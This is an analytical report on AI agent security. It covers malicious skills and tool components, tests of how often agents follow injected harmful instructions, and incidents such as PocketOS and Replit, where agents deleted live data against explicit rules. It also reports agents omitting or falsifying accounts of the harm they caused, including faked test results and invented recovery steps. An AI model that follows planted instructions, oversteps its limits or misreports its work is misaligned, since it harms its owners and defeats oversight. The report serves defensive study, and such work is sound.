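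This result also casts doubt on a claim in *Agent Skills in the Wild* that 5.2% of skills have patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent". If suspicious patterns were such strong evidence, far more than 157 of the 4,287 candidates should have turned out to be malicious.

The 0.16% is probably too low. The researchers didn't run the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, and a skill that activates only on a particular date or request could have seemed harmless in a short test. Chen and colleagues mainly studied leaks from carelessly written but non-malicious skills, but they also found that 83 of 17,022 skills, about 0.5%, were built to steal or attack.

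Two later scans support the view that stricter standards give lower counts. *MalSkills* (2026) searched about 150,000 skills, and its researchers confirmed 400 as malicious. In *Scan Before You Install* (2026), three outside analysts checked a scanner's findings against the code of 1,587 skills and confirmed 41 distinct vulnerabilities.

| Survey | Skills examined | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
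| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 | Skills in which a scanner found any of 14 risky patterns | 26.1% |
| *Scan Before You Install* | 1,587 | Distinct vulnerabilities that analysts confirmed | 41, or 2.6 per 100 skills |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | Skills that reviewers confirmed as malicious | 400, or about 0.3% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | Skills that behaved maliciously in a test and that reviewers confirmed | 157, or 0.16% |

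These shares don't measure the chance that a user's next skill will be malicious, because users don't pick skills at random and the danger varies by marketplace and month. By Cisco's count, about one in five ClawHub skills in March 2026 came from a single malicious campaign.

### Skill-Inject and other tests of malicious skills

A malicious skill's instructions do harm only if the agent follows them. *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents follow such instructions. It added harmful instructions to 23 ordinary skills, for tasks such as making presentations and handling payments, and combined these instructions with realistic user requests to create 202 test cases.

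In 76 cases, the added instruction was plainly harmful, such as deleting all the user's files. In the other 126, whether it was harmful depended on the situation. For example, a presentation skill might tell the agent to back up each finished file to an outside server. This is a sensible precaution if the user's company runs the server, but an attacker who runs it could use the same instruction to steal the files.

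The researchers tested the agent on these ambiguous cases with no guidance, with a company policy that allowed the action, and with a policy that forbade it. An ideal agent would follow the instruction when the policy allows it and refuse when the policy forbids it.

The tests used Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI with models current around the end of 2025. Without guidance, the agents carried out between 41% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 79% (Gemini 3 Flash) of the ambiguous instructions. A policy forbidding the action generally reduced this share, but not to zero. A policy allowing the action also made some models less likely to perform it, so they seem to have become more cautious in general without using the policy to tell the cases apart.

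The plainly harmful instructions are a better measure of security, because no policy could justify them. In single attempts, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed 8.5% of them, Claude Opus 4.5 followed 15.9%, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini followed 68.3%. Repeating the attack with the instruction on different lines of the file often improved the attacker's chances.

Hiding the harmful step in a script instead of stating it in plain text made attacks more successful. The success rate rose from 53.8% to 71.8% for the ambiguous cases and from 53.7% to 62.8% for the plainly harmful ones. In many of the runs with a script, the agent started it without reading it. People often do the same when they install software, but an agent could read a short script in seconds.

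Common defences against prompt injection are less useful against malicious skills. Many try to separate instructions from data and tell the model to ignore any instructions in the data. But a skill consists of instructions that the user wants the agent to follow, so the agent has to work out which are harmful.

Yang, Fu and colleagues found even higher rates. They used six language models to write 2,826 malicious skills and tested them on two agents. Each skill disguised a harmful command as a necessary first step. Gemini CLI acted on the command in about 96% of runs and Qwen Code in about 72% to 74%. The agents explicitly recognised the danger in only 1.99% of all runs. Many of the unsuccessful attacks failed because the agent overlooked the command. The result for Qwen Code is uncertain, since the three models that judged its runs agreed no more often than by chance.

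### Components in the ROGUE-AI replications

Wang and colleagues tested newer models on components from reported incidents. In the 13 ROGUE-AI replications with an untrusted component, the five models caused harm in 49% to 73% of incident runs and in none of the control runs. The incident-run rates were higher than for any other cause.

Even GPT-5.6-luna, which had the lowest rate, ran a malicious skill's installer in all three attempts when a user asked it to set up the skill. It also sent mail in all three attempts through a server that secretly added a recipient, much as postmark-mcp did.

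All five models resisted prompt injection much better. One likely reason is that the user had asked for the component, so following its setup steps was part of the task. An instruction in an unrelated web page is easier to recognise as out of place.

The rates reflect the design of the tests as well as the models' judgement. In two of the replications, a malicious mail server copies every message, so any email the agent sends counts as harm. Even a perfectly careful agent could avoid this only by refusing an ordinary request. The sample is also small, at thirteen replications. The results show that models can't be relied on to stop a malicious component, but they don't show how often users will encounter one.

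### Approving a tool by its name or by its hash

In one of the replications, an MCP tool changes after the user has approved it. Wang and colleagues compared two ways of recording the approval. When the harness stored the tool's name, harm occurred in 15 of 16 runs. When it stored a hash of the tool's description and checked it at every call, harm occurred in none of 16 runs.

A hash function turns a text or file of any length into a short code. The same input always gives the same code, and with a good function, finding two inputs that share a code is impractical. Even a small change to the input gives a completely different code. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the code for "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the code for "Hello" begins with 185f8db3.

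Suppose a user approves a tool called "send_email" with the description "Sends a message to the address given." The harness calculates the hash H of that description and saves it. At each later call, it allows the tool to run only if

H(current description) = H(approved description)

If the description now includes "First attach the user's contact list", the two codes differ and the harness asks the user again. Checking only the name would miss this change, because the tool is still called "send_email".

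A hash of a tool's description could miss a change like the one in postmark-mcp, because a server's publisher can add a hidden recipient in the server's code without changing the description. The harness can also hash the code of a server that runs on the user's machine, but the user has no reliable way to check which code a remote server is running. A matching hash shows only that the current version is the same as the approved one, not that the approved version was safe.

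### Remedies and their limits

Pinning, which means fixing the versions of a program's components, stops unwanted updates from arriving automatically. It protected users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, which had a fixed list of package versions and didn't install the malicious releases from PyPI. The list must also include the packages that other packages bring in. LiteLLM warned that some people had received the malicious versions this way. Pinning doesn't protect against a component that was already malicious when the user chose it. It also blocks security fixes until somebody updates the list, which is a lot of work for software like OpenClaw, with hundreds of security advisories in a few months.

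A less strict alternative is a waiting period, in which the system installs a release only after it has been public for some time, perhaps a few days. This protects users if others discover and remove a bad release before the wait ends. A one-day wait would have been enough for both Cline and LiteLLM, but it wouldn't have protected users from the whole of the July 2026 campaign, which lasted a month. Waiting also leaves known weaknesses open for longer, so organisations need a quick way to exempt urgent fixes. It works only if someone else installs or inspects new releases first.

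Signed publishing attaches cryptographic proof of origin to each release. Cline's npm releases now include a record linking each one to a specific version of the source code and a specific run of the release process. This makes it harder to upload a package from elsewhere with a stolen token. But Endor Labs observes that Cline had apparently set up trusted publishing before the February attack, and the attacker bypassed it with an old long-lived token. These measures give little protection unless maintainers disable publishing with such tokens and users' software rejects releases without a valid signature.

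A valid signature doesn't show that code is harmless. Khan's report described a way into Cline's own release process, where an attacker could have built a malicious version with a genuine record of its origin. A dishonest publisher can also sign malware, as postmark-mcp's developer could have done.

Marketplaces and companies can scan components before people install them. The fixed-rule checks in *Scan Before You Install* took only about 16 minutes for all 1,587 skills. But *MalSkills* found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three marketplaces, including ClawHub, that already advertised security checks. Reviewers rejected 220 of the 620 findings from the *MalSkills* scanner as false alarms.

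False alarms are a bigger problem in real marketplaces than in most tests, because few marketplace skills are malicious. On *MalSkillBench*, where about half the skills are malicious, one scanner found 98.4% of the malicious skills, and 80.5% of its alarms were correct, so it must also have flagged about 23% of the harmless skills. In a marketplace of 100,000 skills with 160 malicious ones, the same rates would give about 157 correct alarms and 23,000 false ones. Reviewers would have to check nearly 150 harmless skills for each malicious one they found.

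Language models can make the review more selective, but they too have trouble with context. The models that Schmotz and colleagues used as reviewers approved 88% to 99% of the clean skills and rejected most of those with harmful instructions. Many of the models also rejected skills with unusual instructions that a company's policy explicitly allowed.

A scanner can access whatever it checks, and often the credentials of the system it runs on, so a compromised scanner can expose both. LiteLLM is suspected to have been compromised through Trivy, one such scanner. It has since moved to a release process with isolated environments, which should limit what a compromised tool at one stage can reach at the next.

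## How ordinary tasks end in deleted or overwritten data

An agent can destroy data even when there is no intruder, leaked key or malicious component. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, deleted its live database during routine work. The founder and the cloud provider both published accounts, which together cover the case from the original task to the recovery.

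### The PocketOS deletion, step by step

The first account is by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X on a Saturday. He wrote that the deletion had happened the previous afternoon, one day after the cloud provider, Railway, made an announcement on 23 April. That dates the deletion to 24 April, as does Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

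The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch, which presumably means that a key or password was not the one a service expected. The agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a unit of cloud storage) at Railway, whereas a cautious programmer would have asked a colleague for the right credential.

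The agent needed a credential to do this, so it searched for one and found a Railway API token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave full access to the company's Railway account, including permission to delete stored data.

The agent then sent Railway a single request. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. The volume held the live database, and as soon as it was deleted, PocketOS could no longer see its backups. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

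When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether staging and the live system shared the volume. This statement, which the press called a confession, is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, because a language model can produce a fluent explanation whether or not it matches what led to the action.

ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* provides better evidence. Crane shared his screen with its interviewer and showed the file where the agent found the token, Railway's record of the deletion, and the project's rules for the agent. The rules prohibited guessing, as well as running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. ServiceNow has a commercial interest because it sells a product for controlling agents, but these records support the main steps of the incident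 without relying on the agent's own account.

### What PocketOS got back

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that no longer had a record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything newer. His post therefore describes three months of reservations as gone, and 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports the same loss.

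The loss was temporary. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's 27 April post announcing that Railway had recovered the data. Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, says the customer is "back up with all their data". Neither company published a comparison of the records before and after, but Crane, who would have had reason to complain if data were still missing, thanked God for its return.

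The two accounts still differ on the backups. Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and concludes that his were lost. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made them look unavailable. He adds that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site for every customer, but he doesn't specify which copy the company used. Either way, Crane could not see or restore the surviving copy himself, so he had to run his business without it for three days.

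Other customers could not have counted on the same outcome. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a database volume. A Railway employee replied in the support forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. The 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions through Railway's website. Railway has since extended the window to deletions through the API.

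### Who was at fault

Crane blames both Cursor and Railway. He writes that Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive actions, and that he had followed the industry's advice by choosing a leading model and giving it explicit safety rules. He considers Railway's failures worse because they affect every customer. Railway's API deleted live data without confirmation, it stored backups on the same volume as the original data, and every token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything.

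Abdelwahab disputes the last point. Railway also offers tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and PocketOS's token had the widest access available. But he concedes that the choice wasn't obvious when creating a token and that the easiest way to create one gave it more access than the job needed.

Both have a point, but the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes mainly limit where a token works, while Crane wanted to limit what it could do. A token for managing the live site's domains would have needed access to the live project, so it might still have been able to delete that project's storage. If the token could only change domains, the agent's bad guess would have caused only an error message.

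Some social media users blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access. He replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds AI agent deletes company database*. That fairly describes his intention, but the agent's ambient authority covered the token once somebody saved it in a file the agent could open. Crane's stronger defence is that PocketOS didn't know what the token could do and would never have stored it otherwise.

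The model deleted a volume that nobody had asked it to delete, based on a guess, even though its instructions had a rule against doing so. The token and the API determined how much damage the deletion could do. ServiceNow therefore goes too far when it argues that the model didn't fail and that everything around it did. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion.

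### Ignored instructions, wrong targets and forgotten limits

PocketOS combined several weaknesses. Other incidents show some of them separately.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was testing Replit's coding agent and had ordered it to observe a code freeze. The agent still wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had panicked after its queries came back empty. It had kept a working connection to the live database, so the freeze depended on the model obeying it.

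Replit's chief executive publicly promised Lemkin a refund, but *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) points out that this depended on the executive's goodwill. The paper also notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms from mid-2025 cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. A company that pays a few hundred dollars a month for an agent could therefore lose far more than it can claim back.

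Claude Code used Terraform to delete the cloud systems behind the live site of DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. Terraform keeps a list of the cloud resources it manages and can delete everything on the list with one command. The command runs even if the list is out of date or belongs to another environment, so an agent trying to remove test systems can delete the live ones. Wang and colleagues class the case as a wrong target. Of the 25 incidents in their replication pool with that cause, 21 involved coding agents, perhaps because developers often manage test and live systems from the same computer with the same commands.

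In September 2026, an agent misread a folder link and deleted 48,000 files. A folder link looks like an ordinary folder but points to files stored elsewhere, so deleting its contents, rather than just the link, deletes the real files.

Anthropic's desktop agent Cowork also mistook a stand-in for the data itself, in this case with files in Apple's cloud storage, iCloud. To save space, iCloud can move a document's contents to Apple's servers and leave an empty placeholder on the computer. While reorganising a user's documents, Cowork copied the empty placeholders to a new location and deleted the originals.

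In the OpenClaw mailbox incident, the owner told the assistant only to suggest which emails to delete. Hua and colleagues identify the owner as an alignment director at Meta Superintelligence Labs. As the assistant worked through the large inbox, the harness shortened the conversation and dropped the instruction. The assistant then deleted more than 200 emails. Even a model that always follows instructions could have done the same, because the instruction was no longer in the prompt.

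### 290 public reports of file misuse

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub's issue pages and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a government database of vulnerabilities. They left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61). Like other incident counts, these totals aren't failure rates.

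The researchers first read 100 reports themselves to define their categories. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its labels and refined the definitions. They sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits in which someone demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated effect.

Across the 207 reports of incidents and exploits, agents wrongly wrote to files in 44%, deleted files in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. Writing does damage when it replaces something valuable, such as working code with a stub or real records with invented ones. Safeguards against deletion alone would therefore miss the largest group. In 42% of the reports, the damage reached system files, personal files or secrets outside the project folder.

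### How models go wrong

Zhong and colleagues identify the model's behaviour as a cause in 168 of the 290 reports. The table lists the errors they found. One report can involve several errors, so the counts add up to more than 168.

| Model error | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | 76 | The user asks the agent to archive files, and it deletes them. |
| Wrong scope | 50 | The user asks the agent to delete only the files it created, and it deletes all the project's code. |
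| Ignored instruction | 38 | The agent acknowledges a rule and then breaks it. |
| Forgotten instruction | 28 | The harness drops a rule when it shortens a long conversation. |
| Misused tool | 27 | Misplaced quotation marks in a command wipe an entire drive. |
| Prompt injection | 21 | The agent follows text planted in a project file or web page. |

An agent with a sensible plan can still destroy data by misusing a tool. One agent tried to delete a file named with a single tilde (~). Command interpreters on Unix-like systems treat an unquoted tilde as shorthand for the user's home folder, so the command deleted the home folder instead. Mistakes like this appear in only 27 reports. Wrong goals and wrong scopes are far more common, and in those cases the command may do exactly what the agent intended.

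Losses like the one in the OpenClaw mailbox fall into the category of forgotten instructions. Zhong and colleagues argue that a better model alone can't solve this problem, because no model can follow an instruction it no longer has. A better model might still request confirmation before deleting hundreds of emails, but it would do so without access to the limit its owner had set.

Agents also do damage while trying to repair something. One agent corrupted a settings file while installing an MCP server, then deleted it, destroying the settings and access tokens for every server the user had connected. Another was trying to restore a missing code file and removed the user's entire set of programming tools.

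The harness was a contributing cause in 218 reports, for example when it let through a command that its rules should have stopped. Users' approval habits were a contributing cause in 105. The harness was a cause in more reports than the model was, but the sample probably exaggerates this difference. It includes 83 reports of weaknesses with no demonstrated effect, and many of these are likely to be about flaws in a harness.

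### How much of the damage is permanent

Of the reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell whether recovery was possible, 40% describe losses that users could not fully reverse. In 23%, users lost everything affected, such as personal files without a backup. In another 17%, they lost part of it, such as code written since the programmer last saved a version. Recovery was easy in 31% and took substantial effort in 29%.

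Minor accidents often go unreported, so the true share of easy recoveries is probably higher. Early reports can also be wrong about the outcome. Based on Crane's first post, PocketOS would count as a partial loss, but it recovered its data three days after the deletion.

Whether the damage can be undone depends largely on what data the agent affected. Programmers usually keep earlier versions of their code and can often restore one with a single command, but a family may have only one copy of its photographs. Restoring a backup cannot undo the leak of a key or other secret, because anyone who has seen it still has it.

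### Whether agents recognise the danger

An agent that wipes a database might have missed the danger or noticed it and continued. Wang and colleagues tried to distinguish between these explanations in their ROGUE-AI replications.

GPT-5.6-sol read the records of 164 harmful sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash to see what the agents had written before doing harm. In 64 sessions, the agent had already received output that showed the hazard, such as a list of files with a size of zero. The agent quoted this evidence in 15 sessions but didn't treat it as a risk. Neither agent named the hazard before acting in any of the 164 sessions.

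In the other 100 sessions, nothing the agent had read showed the hazard, so it would have had to look for it. A person about to run an unfamiliar project's tests might first check which database they use, but these agents usually didn't. The zero comes from a single model's reading of what the agents wrote, which may not reflect everything that influenced their choices, so the researchers also tested the explanation by experiment.

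### Warnings, rules and safer routes

If agents do harm because they don't recognise a hazard, telling them about it should help. For each of the five main models, Wang and colleagues reran the 7 to 11 replications in which that model had caused harm in at least two of three runs. They changed one thing at a time and ran each version three to five times.

One change was to add a note after every tool output, stating the hazard and its consequence. In the Replit replication, for example, the note warned that the tests would drop the production database. A second version stated the hazard but not its consequence. A third was a neutral note of the same length, to check whether extra text alone would make an agent more careful.

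| Change | Sessions that ended in harm, across the five models |
|---|---|
| No change | 85% to 98% |
| Neutral note | 83% to 98% |
| Note with the fact only | 58% to 82% |
| Note with the fact and its consequence | 1 of 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at most 62% for the others |
| User's message repeats the existing rule | 67% to 80% |
| Environment contains a safe method that the task doesn't mention | 67% to 100% |
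| Task names the safe method | 17% to 60% |

The neutral note made almost no difference, so the content of the warning mattered. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, most of the benefit came from stating the consequence. The model caused harm in 58% of sessions when the note gave only the fact, and in 1 of 40 when the note also gave the consequence. It could apparently avoid the harm once it knew the consequence, but it often failed to work that out for itself.

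Repeating the rule helped much less than offering a safe method. Suppose a user writes "do not change production data" and then asks the agent to check a repair. An agent that wrongly thinks the tests use a temporary database can run them and believe it is following the rule. Repeating the rule doesn't correct the mistake about the database. The comparison is approximate, because the researchers could test a repeated rule only in replications that already had a rule, and a safe method only in those that offered one.

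Pressure in the task also made harm more likely, especially with the two GPT models. Without it, GPT-5.6-sol caused harm in only 16% of sessions.

Somebody has to know about a hazard before they can write a warning about it. Wang and colleagues knew what would go wrong because they had built the trap, but at PocketOS nobody had realised that the domain token could delete a database. Warnings are more practical when a program can work out the consequence itself. For instance, a test program could report which database it is about to erase, and a cloud service could report that a volume is in use by a live site.

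### The moment before the harmful step

The rerun sessions can unfold differently from the start, which makes it hard to tell what influenced the model's choice of the harmful step. Wang and colleagues therefore stopped 208 harmful sessions just before the first harmful step. They had the same model choose its next step five times with nothing changed, and again after each of several small edits. One edit removed the task's request for the harmful step, another added a warning, and another repeated the rule.

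The researchers counted an edit as revealing a cause only if it cut the rate of harm by at least half, the 95% statistical ranges (Wilson intervals) around the two rates did not overlap, and a neutral note in the same place did not produce the same drop. With five tries with the edit and five without, harm effectively had to fall from five out of five to none. The range is 57% to 100% for five harmful choices out of five and 0% to 43% for none. For four out of five, it starts at 38%, which overlaps with the range for none.

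At least one edit passed this test in 118 of the 208 sessions. In 94 of those, the causes included a request for the harmful step, a hazard that the agent had never seen, or both. A user can request a harmful step without meaning harm, for example by asking for a tidy folder when tidying it involves deleting the originals.

Repeating the rule worked better here than in the full reruns. It passed the test in 32 sessions, perhaps because the model read the reminder immediately before choosing rather than many steps earlier. The timing of warnings also mattered, but the best timing varied by session. In 6 sessions, a warning helped only if it came in the last tool output before the harmful step, and in 19, only if it came in the first tool output.

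In another 42 sessions, no edit was enough to prevent the harm, and the model usually took the harmful step even with a warning directly in front of it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounted for 22 of these sessions (45% of its harmful sessions) and Gemini 3.5 Flash for 15 (31%). The other three models had 5 between them, and GPT-5.6-luna had none. Ignorance therefore explains much of the harm by some models but much less by others. Warnings would protect an owner well with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and poorly with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

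Only 14 of the 208 sessions looked like rare slips, in which the model usually chose differently when retried. Most of the harmful choices were repeatable, so running the agent again in the same situation would often lead to the same loss.

### Whether a better model would help

Crane argued that vendors couldn't blame his choice of model, since he was already using the best one available. ROGUE-AI offers some support for his view that the surroundings matter more than the model. Differences between the replications account for 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, and differences between the models account for only 2%. All five models caused harm in 18 of the replications, and none did in 51.

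However, the five models Wang and colleagues compared were all current, so the 2% doesn't measure progress over time. Older or weaker models repeated many incidents that these five avoided, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 avoided five incidents that at least four of the five repeated. A better model may therefore help a good deal with a particular known mistake, but the choice among today's leading models matters less than whether the agent can reach a live database.

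Models also differ in how well they follow explicit orders. Eight replications recreate incidents in which an agent broke a user's rule, such as a code freeze. The two GPT models caused no harm in these tests, while the other three caused harm in 23% to 30% of runs. The problem Lemkin had in 2025 is therefore much reduced in some models but still present in others.

### Ten accidents replayed in Codex and Claude Code

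Wang and colleagues also ran ten of the replications in two finished products, Codex with GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The ten included the Replit deletion, a Terraform deletion with an outdated list of resources, and Cowork's deletion of iCloud documents. They ran each replication three times per product, in unattended mode.

Both products caused harm in only one of the ten replications, the iCloud deletion, but they did so in all three sessions of it, which makes 3 harmful sessions out of 30 for each. In the Replit replication, both models asked for permission because of the code freeze. Neither product caused harm in the 30 control sessions.

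In the iCloud case, an agent can check its copies and still delete the user's documents. A careful agent compares each copy with its original before deleting the original, often by checking that their hashes match, but an empty copy of an empty placeholder passes that comparison. Claude Sonnet 5.5 avoided this mistake when the researchers tested it in their own agent loop, although they didn't test it in Claude Code.

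The low rate doesn't seem to come from better harnesses. In the researchers' simple loop, the same two models caused harm in 3 and 4 of 30 sessions on the same ten replications. The commercial products, with approval prompts switched off, were about as safe as that loop. Apparently, either the models had learned to handle most of these situations or the replications were easier than the real events.

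Memorised news stories are an unlikely explanation. Three models shown the opening of each of the 108 replications correctly named the incident for only 12. The five main models caused harm in 7 of those 12 and in 48 of the other 96, so harm was no less common in the recognisable incidents.

Three attempts per replication is a small number. If an agent does no harm in n runs, the upper end of the Wilson range for its true rate of harm is

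z² / (n + z²), where z = 1.96

This gives about 12% for the 27 harmless sessions in the nine other replications combined, and 56% for any one of those replications, which had three runs each. The pooled figure is more reassuring, but it treats nine different situations as the same, and results in the full set of replications vary enormously between situations.

The results suggest that current coding agents are less likely to repeat the best-known accidents in the same way. An agent told about a code freeze will often respect it, and the two products left the live systems alone in the Terraform replication. The remaining risk is greatest when the agent's usual checks don't reveal the danger, as with the iCloud placeholders, or when the agent has more authority than anyone realises, as at PocketOS.

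A low rate can still produce many losses when millions of people use agents. The expected number of losses is

number of sessions × share of sessions with a hazard × chance of harm when a hazard is present

As an illustration, if people ran 10 million sessions a day, one in 10,000 contained a serious hazard, and the agent did harm in a tenth of those, there would be 100 losses a day, although each user's risk would be only one in 100,000 per session. The ROGUE-AI tests provide estimates only of how often an agent does harm when a hazard is present. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many sessions contain a serious hazard, which depends on how people store credentials, separate test systems from live ones, and keep backups.

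## Why the damage is often noticed too late

Damage caused by an agent may go unnoticed for days or months, while a thief keeps using a stolen key or faulty records spread to other systems. In other cases, the owner notices within seconds, but the agent has already done something nobody can reverse. Better monitoring helps with slow discovery, but it does little about actions that finish before anyone can respond.

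Zhong and colleagues examined reports of agents misusing files and recorded when the affected users noticed the harm. Where this was known, 83% noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware (the shares add up to 101% because of rounding). These figures probably make discovery look faster than it is. Users who never notice the damage can't report it, so their cases enter the sample only when someone else reports them, as security researchers did here.

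### Noticing at once and still losing the data

An agent can delete files much faster than a person can react. In the September 2026 incident with the misread folder link, an agent deleted 48,000 files. Suppose a deletion of that size runs at a steady pace and takes 103 seconds. The number of files lost by the time someone stops it is

files lost = (48,000 / 103) × t ≈ 466 × t

where t is the number of seconds since the deletion began. A user who stops the agent after ten seconds has lost about 4,660 files, and one who takes half a minute has lost about 14,000. Ten seconds is already quick. The user has to be watching, realise that the deletion is wrong and know how to stop it.

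The formula doesn't apply when a single request deletes everything. PocketOS's agent sent one such request, and the company's live database was gone nine seconds later. Stopping the agent after the request had reached the cloud provider would not have saved the database.

Reacting quickly to a deleted file on a personal computer used to help more than it does now. When a system deletes a file from a magnetic hard disk, it normally removes only the record of where the file is. The contents stay on the disk until something overwrites them, so an owner who stops using the disk at once can often get them back. Many solid-state drives use TRIM, a feature that lets the operating system mark storage blocks as no longer needed. The drive can then clear those blocks, often before the owner tries to recover the file.

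In one such case, according to the website The CyberSec Guru, an agent's deletion command spread from a Linux environment to the drives of the Windows computer hosting it and destroyed data from several unrelated projects, and TRIM made the files unrecoverable. The website is a weak source for the details of the case, but it is well established that deleted files are harder to recover from solid-state drives with TRIM than from conventional hard drives.

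### Noticing late or never

Some damage goes unnoticed because the agent appears to have succeeded. Zhong and colleagues point out that users may not miss deleted code, especially if the errors disappear with it. A developer who asked an agent to fix an error sees that the message is gone and moves on, and may discover weeks later that a feature is gone too. Overwritten files can be just as hard to spot because the file names in the folder haven't changed.

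Most of the users who remained unaware of the damage were victims of credential theft. A credential still works for its owner after someone copies it, and by default, most computers don't record every file a program reads. The owner may find out only when a bill arrives or a service reports unusual activity.

Even a company that keeps records of its agents' work can take a long time to find a problem in them. OpenAI's security team took up to 54 days to record its agent's break-in at the Australian health portal, and Services Australia received the company's email about it only after 83 days. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, and the intrusion continued over a weekend before the company detected it, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

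Late discovery can also turn a recoverable loss into a permanent one. Many services keep deleted data for a limited time. If the service keeps it for a period R and the owner notices after a delay d, the owner can restore the data only if

d < R

Railway, for example, gives customers 48 hours to restore a deleted volume. If a company's agent deletes one at six on Friday evening and staff don't notice until nine on Monday morning, they are 15 hours too late.

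### What agents report after doing harm

Zhong and colleagues found that agents are usually poor at warning users of damage, even though the agent is present when it happens and would be the most convenient source of warning. In the reports where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing were wrong in 68% of cases, recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and made false statements in the remaining 11%.

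One agent reported "No problems occurred" immediately after erasing a file. Others said they had fixed every bug when they had fixed none, faked test results, or invented steps for recovering lost data. Invented recovery steps are especially harmful because the user may waste the short time in which the data can still be recovered.

Zhong and colleagues describe the false statements as lies, but some may result from incomplete information. A model writes its report from the text in its prompt, and a command's output often doesn't show everything the command did. If a build script secretly copies an SSH key, for example, the agent may see only a message that the build succeeded, and its report will be wrong even if it accurately reflects that message. This doesn't explain the cases where the agent made up test results.

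In the ROGUE-AI replications, Wang and colleagues used a program to check for harm after each session, so they could compare the agents' reports with what had happened. Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions (57%), and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49 (37%). These counts combine omissions with denials, so they don't show how often the agents said something false. The difference between the models also doesn't show that one is more honest, because they did harm in different sessions and some kinds of harm are easier to see.

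Many of the omissions are unsurprising because the agents had often read nothing that showed the hazard. An agent may run a test suite without knowing that the tests use the live database, then truthfully report that the tests passed.

A user who lets an agent work unattended may read only its final message. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, that user would have missed the harm in more than half of harmful sessions. Asking the agent whether anything went wrong is unreliable, because its answer may rely on the same incomplete information.

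A better check is to examine the data directly, as the ROGUE-AI program did. A company could count the records in its important tables before and after each session and send an alert if the number drops sharply. That would catch a wiped table within minutes. The check would miss records that the agent had replaced with invented ones, unless it also compared their contents, and it couldn't detect a copied password.

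### Why the logs look normal

Companies keep logs of who signed in, which commands they ran and which data they opened. Security software searches these logs for signs of an intruder, such as repeated wrong passwords or a sign-in from an unfamiliar country. An agent's mistakes seldom leave such signs. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that an agent signs in, opens sensitive systems and acts for a person with that person's permissions.

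Suppose a developer named Maria asks an agent to tidy up a test database, and the agent deletes a table of live bookings by mistake. The log entry contains the time, the account name "maria", the command and a note that it succeeded. The entry would look the same if Maria had deliberately deleted the table herself, because it doesn't show that an agent chose the command or that she wanted something else.

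Giving the agent its own account would fix part of this problem. TechRepublic's *AI Agents Are Creating Insider Security Threat Blind Spots, Research Finds* describes one product for this, Microsoft Entra Agent ID, which assigns each agent a unique identifier. An investigator could then separate the agent's actions from Maria's and look up everything else the agent had done. But the log still wouldn't show whether anyone had asked for the deletion.

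An opinion article in SC Media makes the same point with a carefully configured agent. The agent has its own credential, only the privileges it needs and all its secrets in a vault. Its job is to sort support emails. One email contains an instruction to forward whatever the agent finds to an outside address, and the agent does so. No identity check fails, because nobody has stolen a credential and the agent is using its own.

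In March 2026, an AI agent at Meta passed every identity check and still exposed sensitive data to employees who weren't authorised to see it, according to OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can't stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds*. Identity checks establish which account is acting and what it may access, but not whether an action makes sense for the task.

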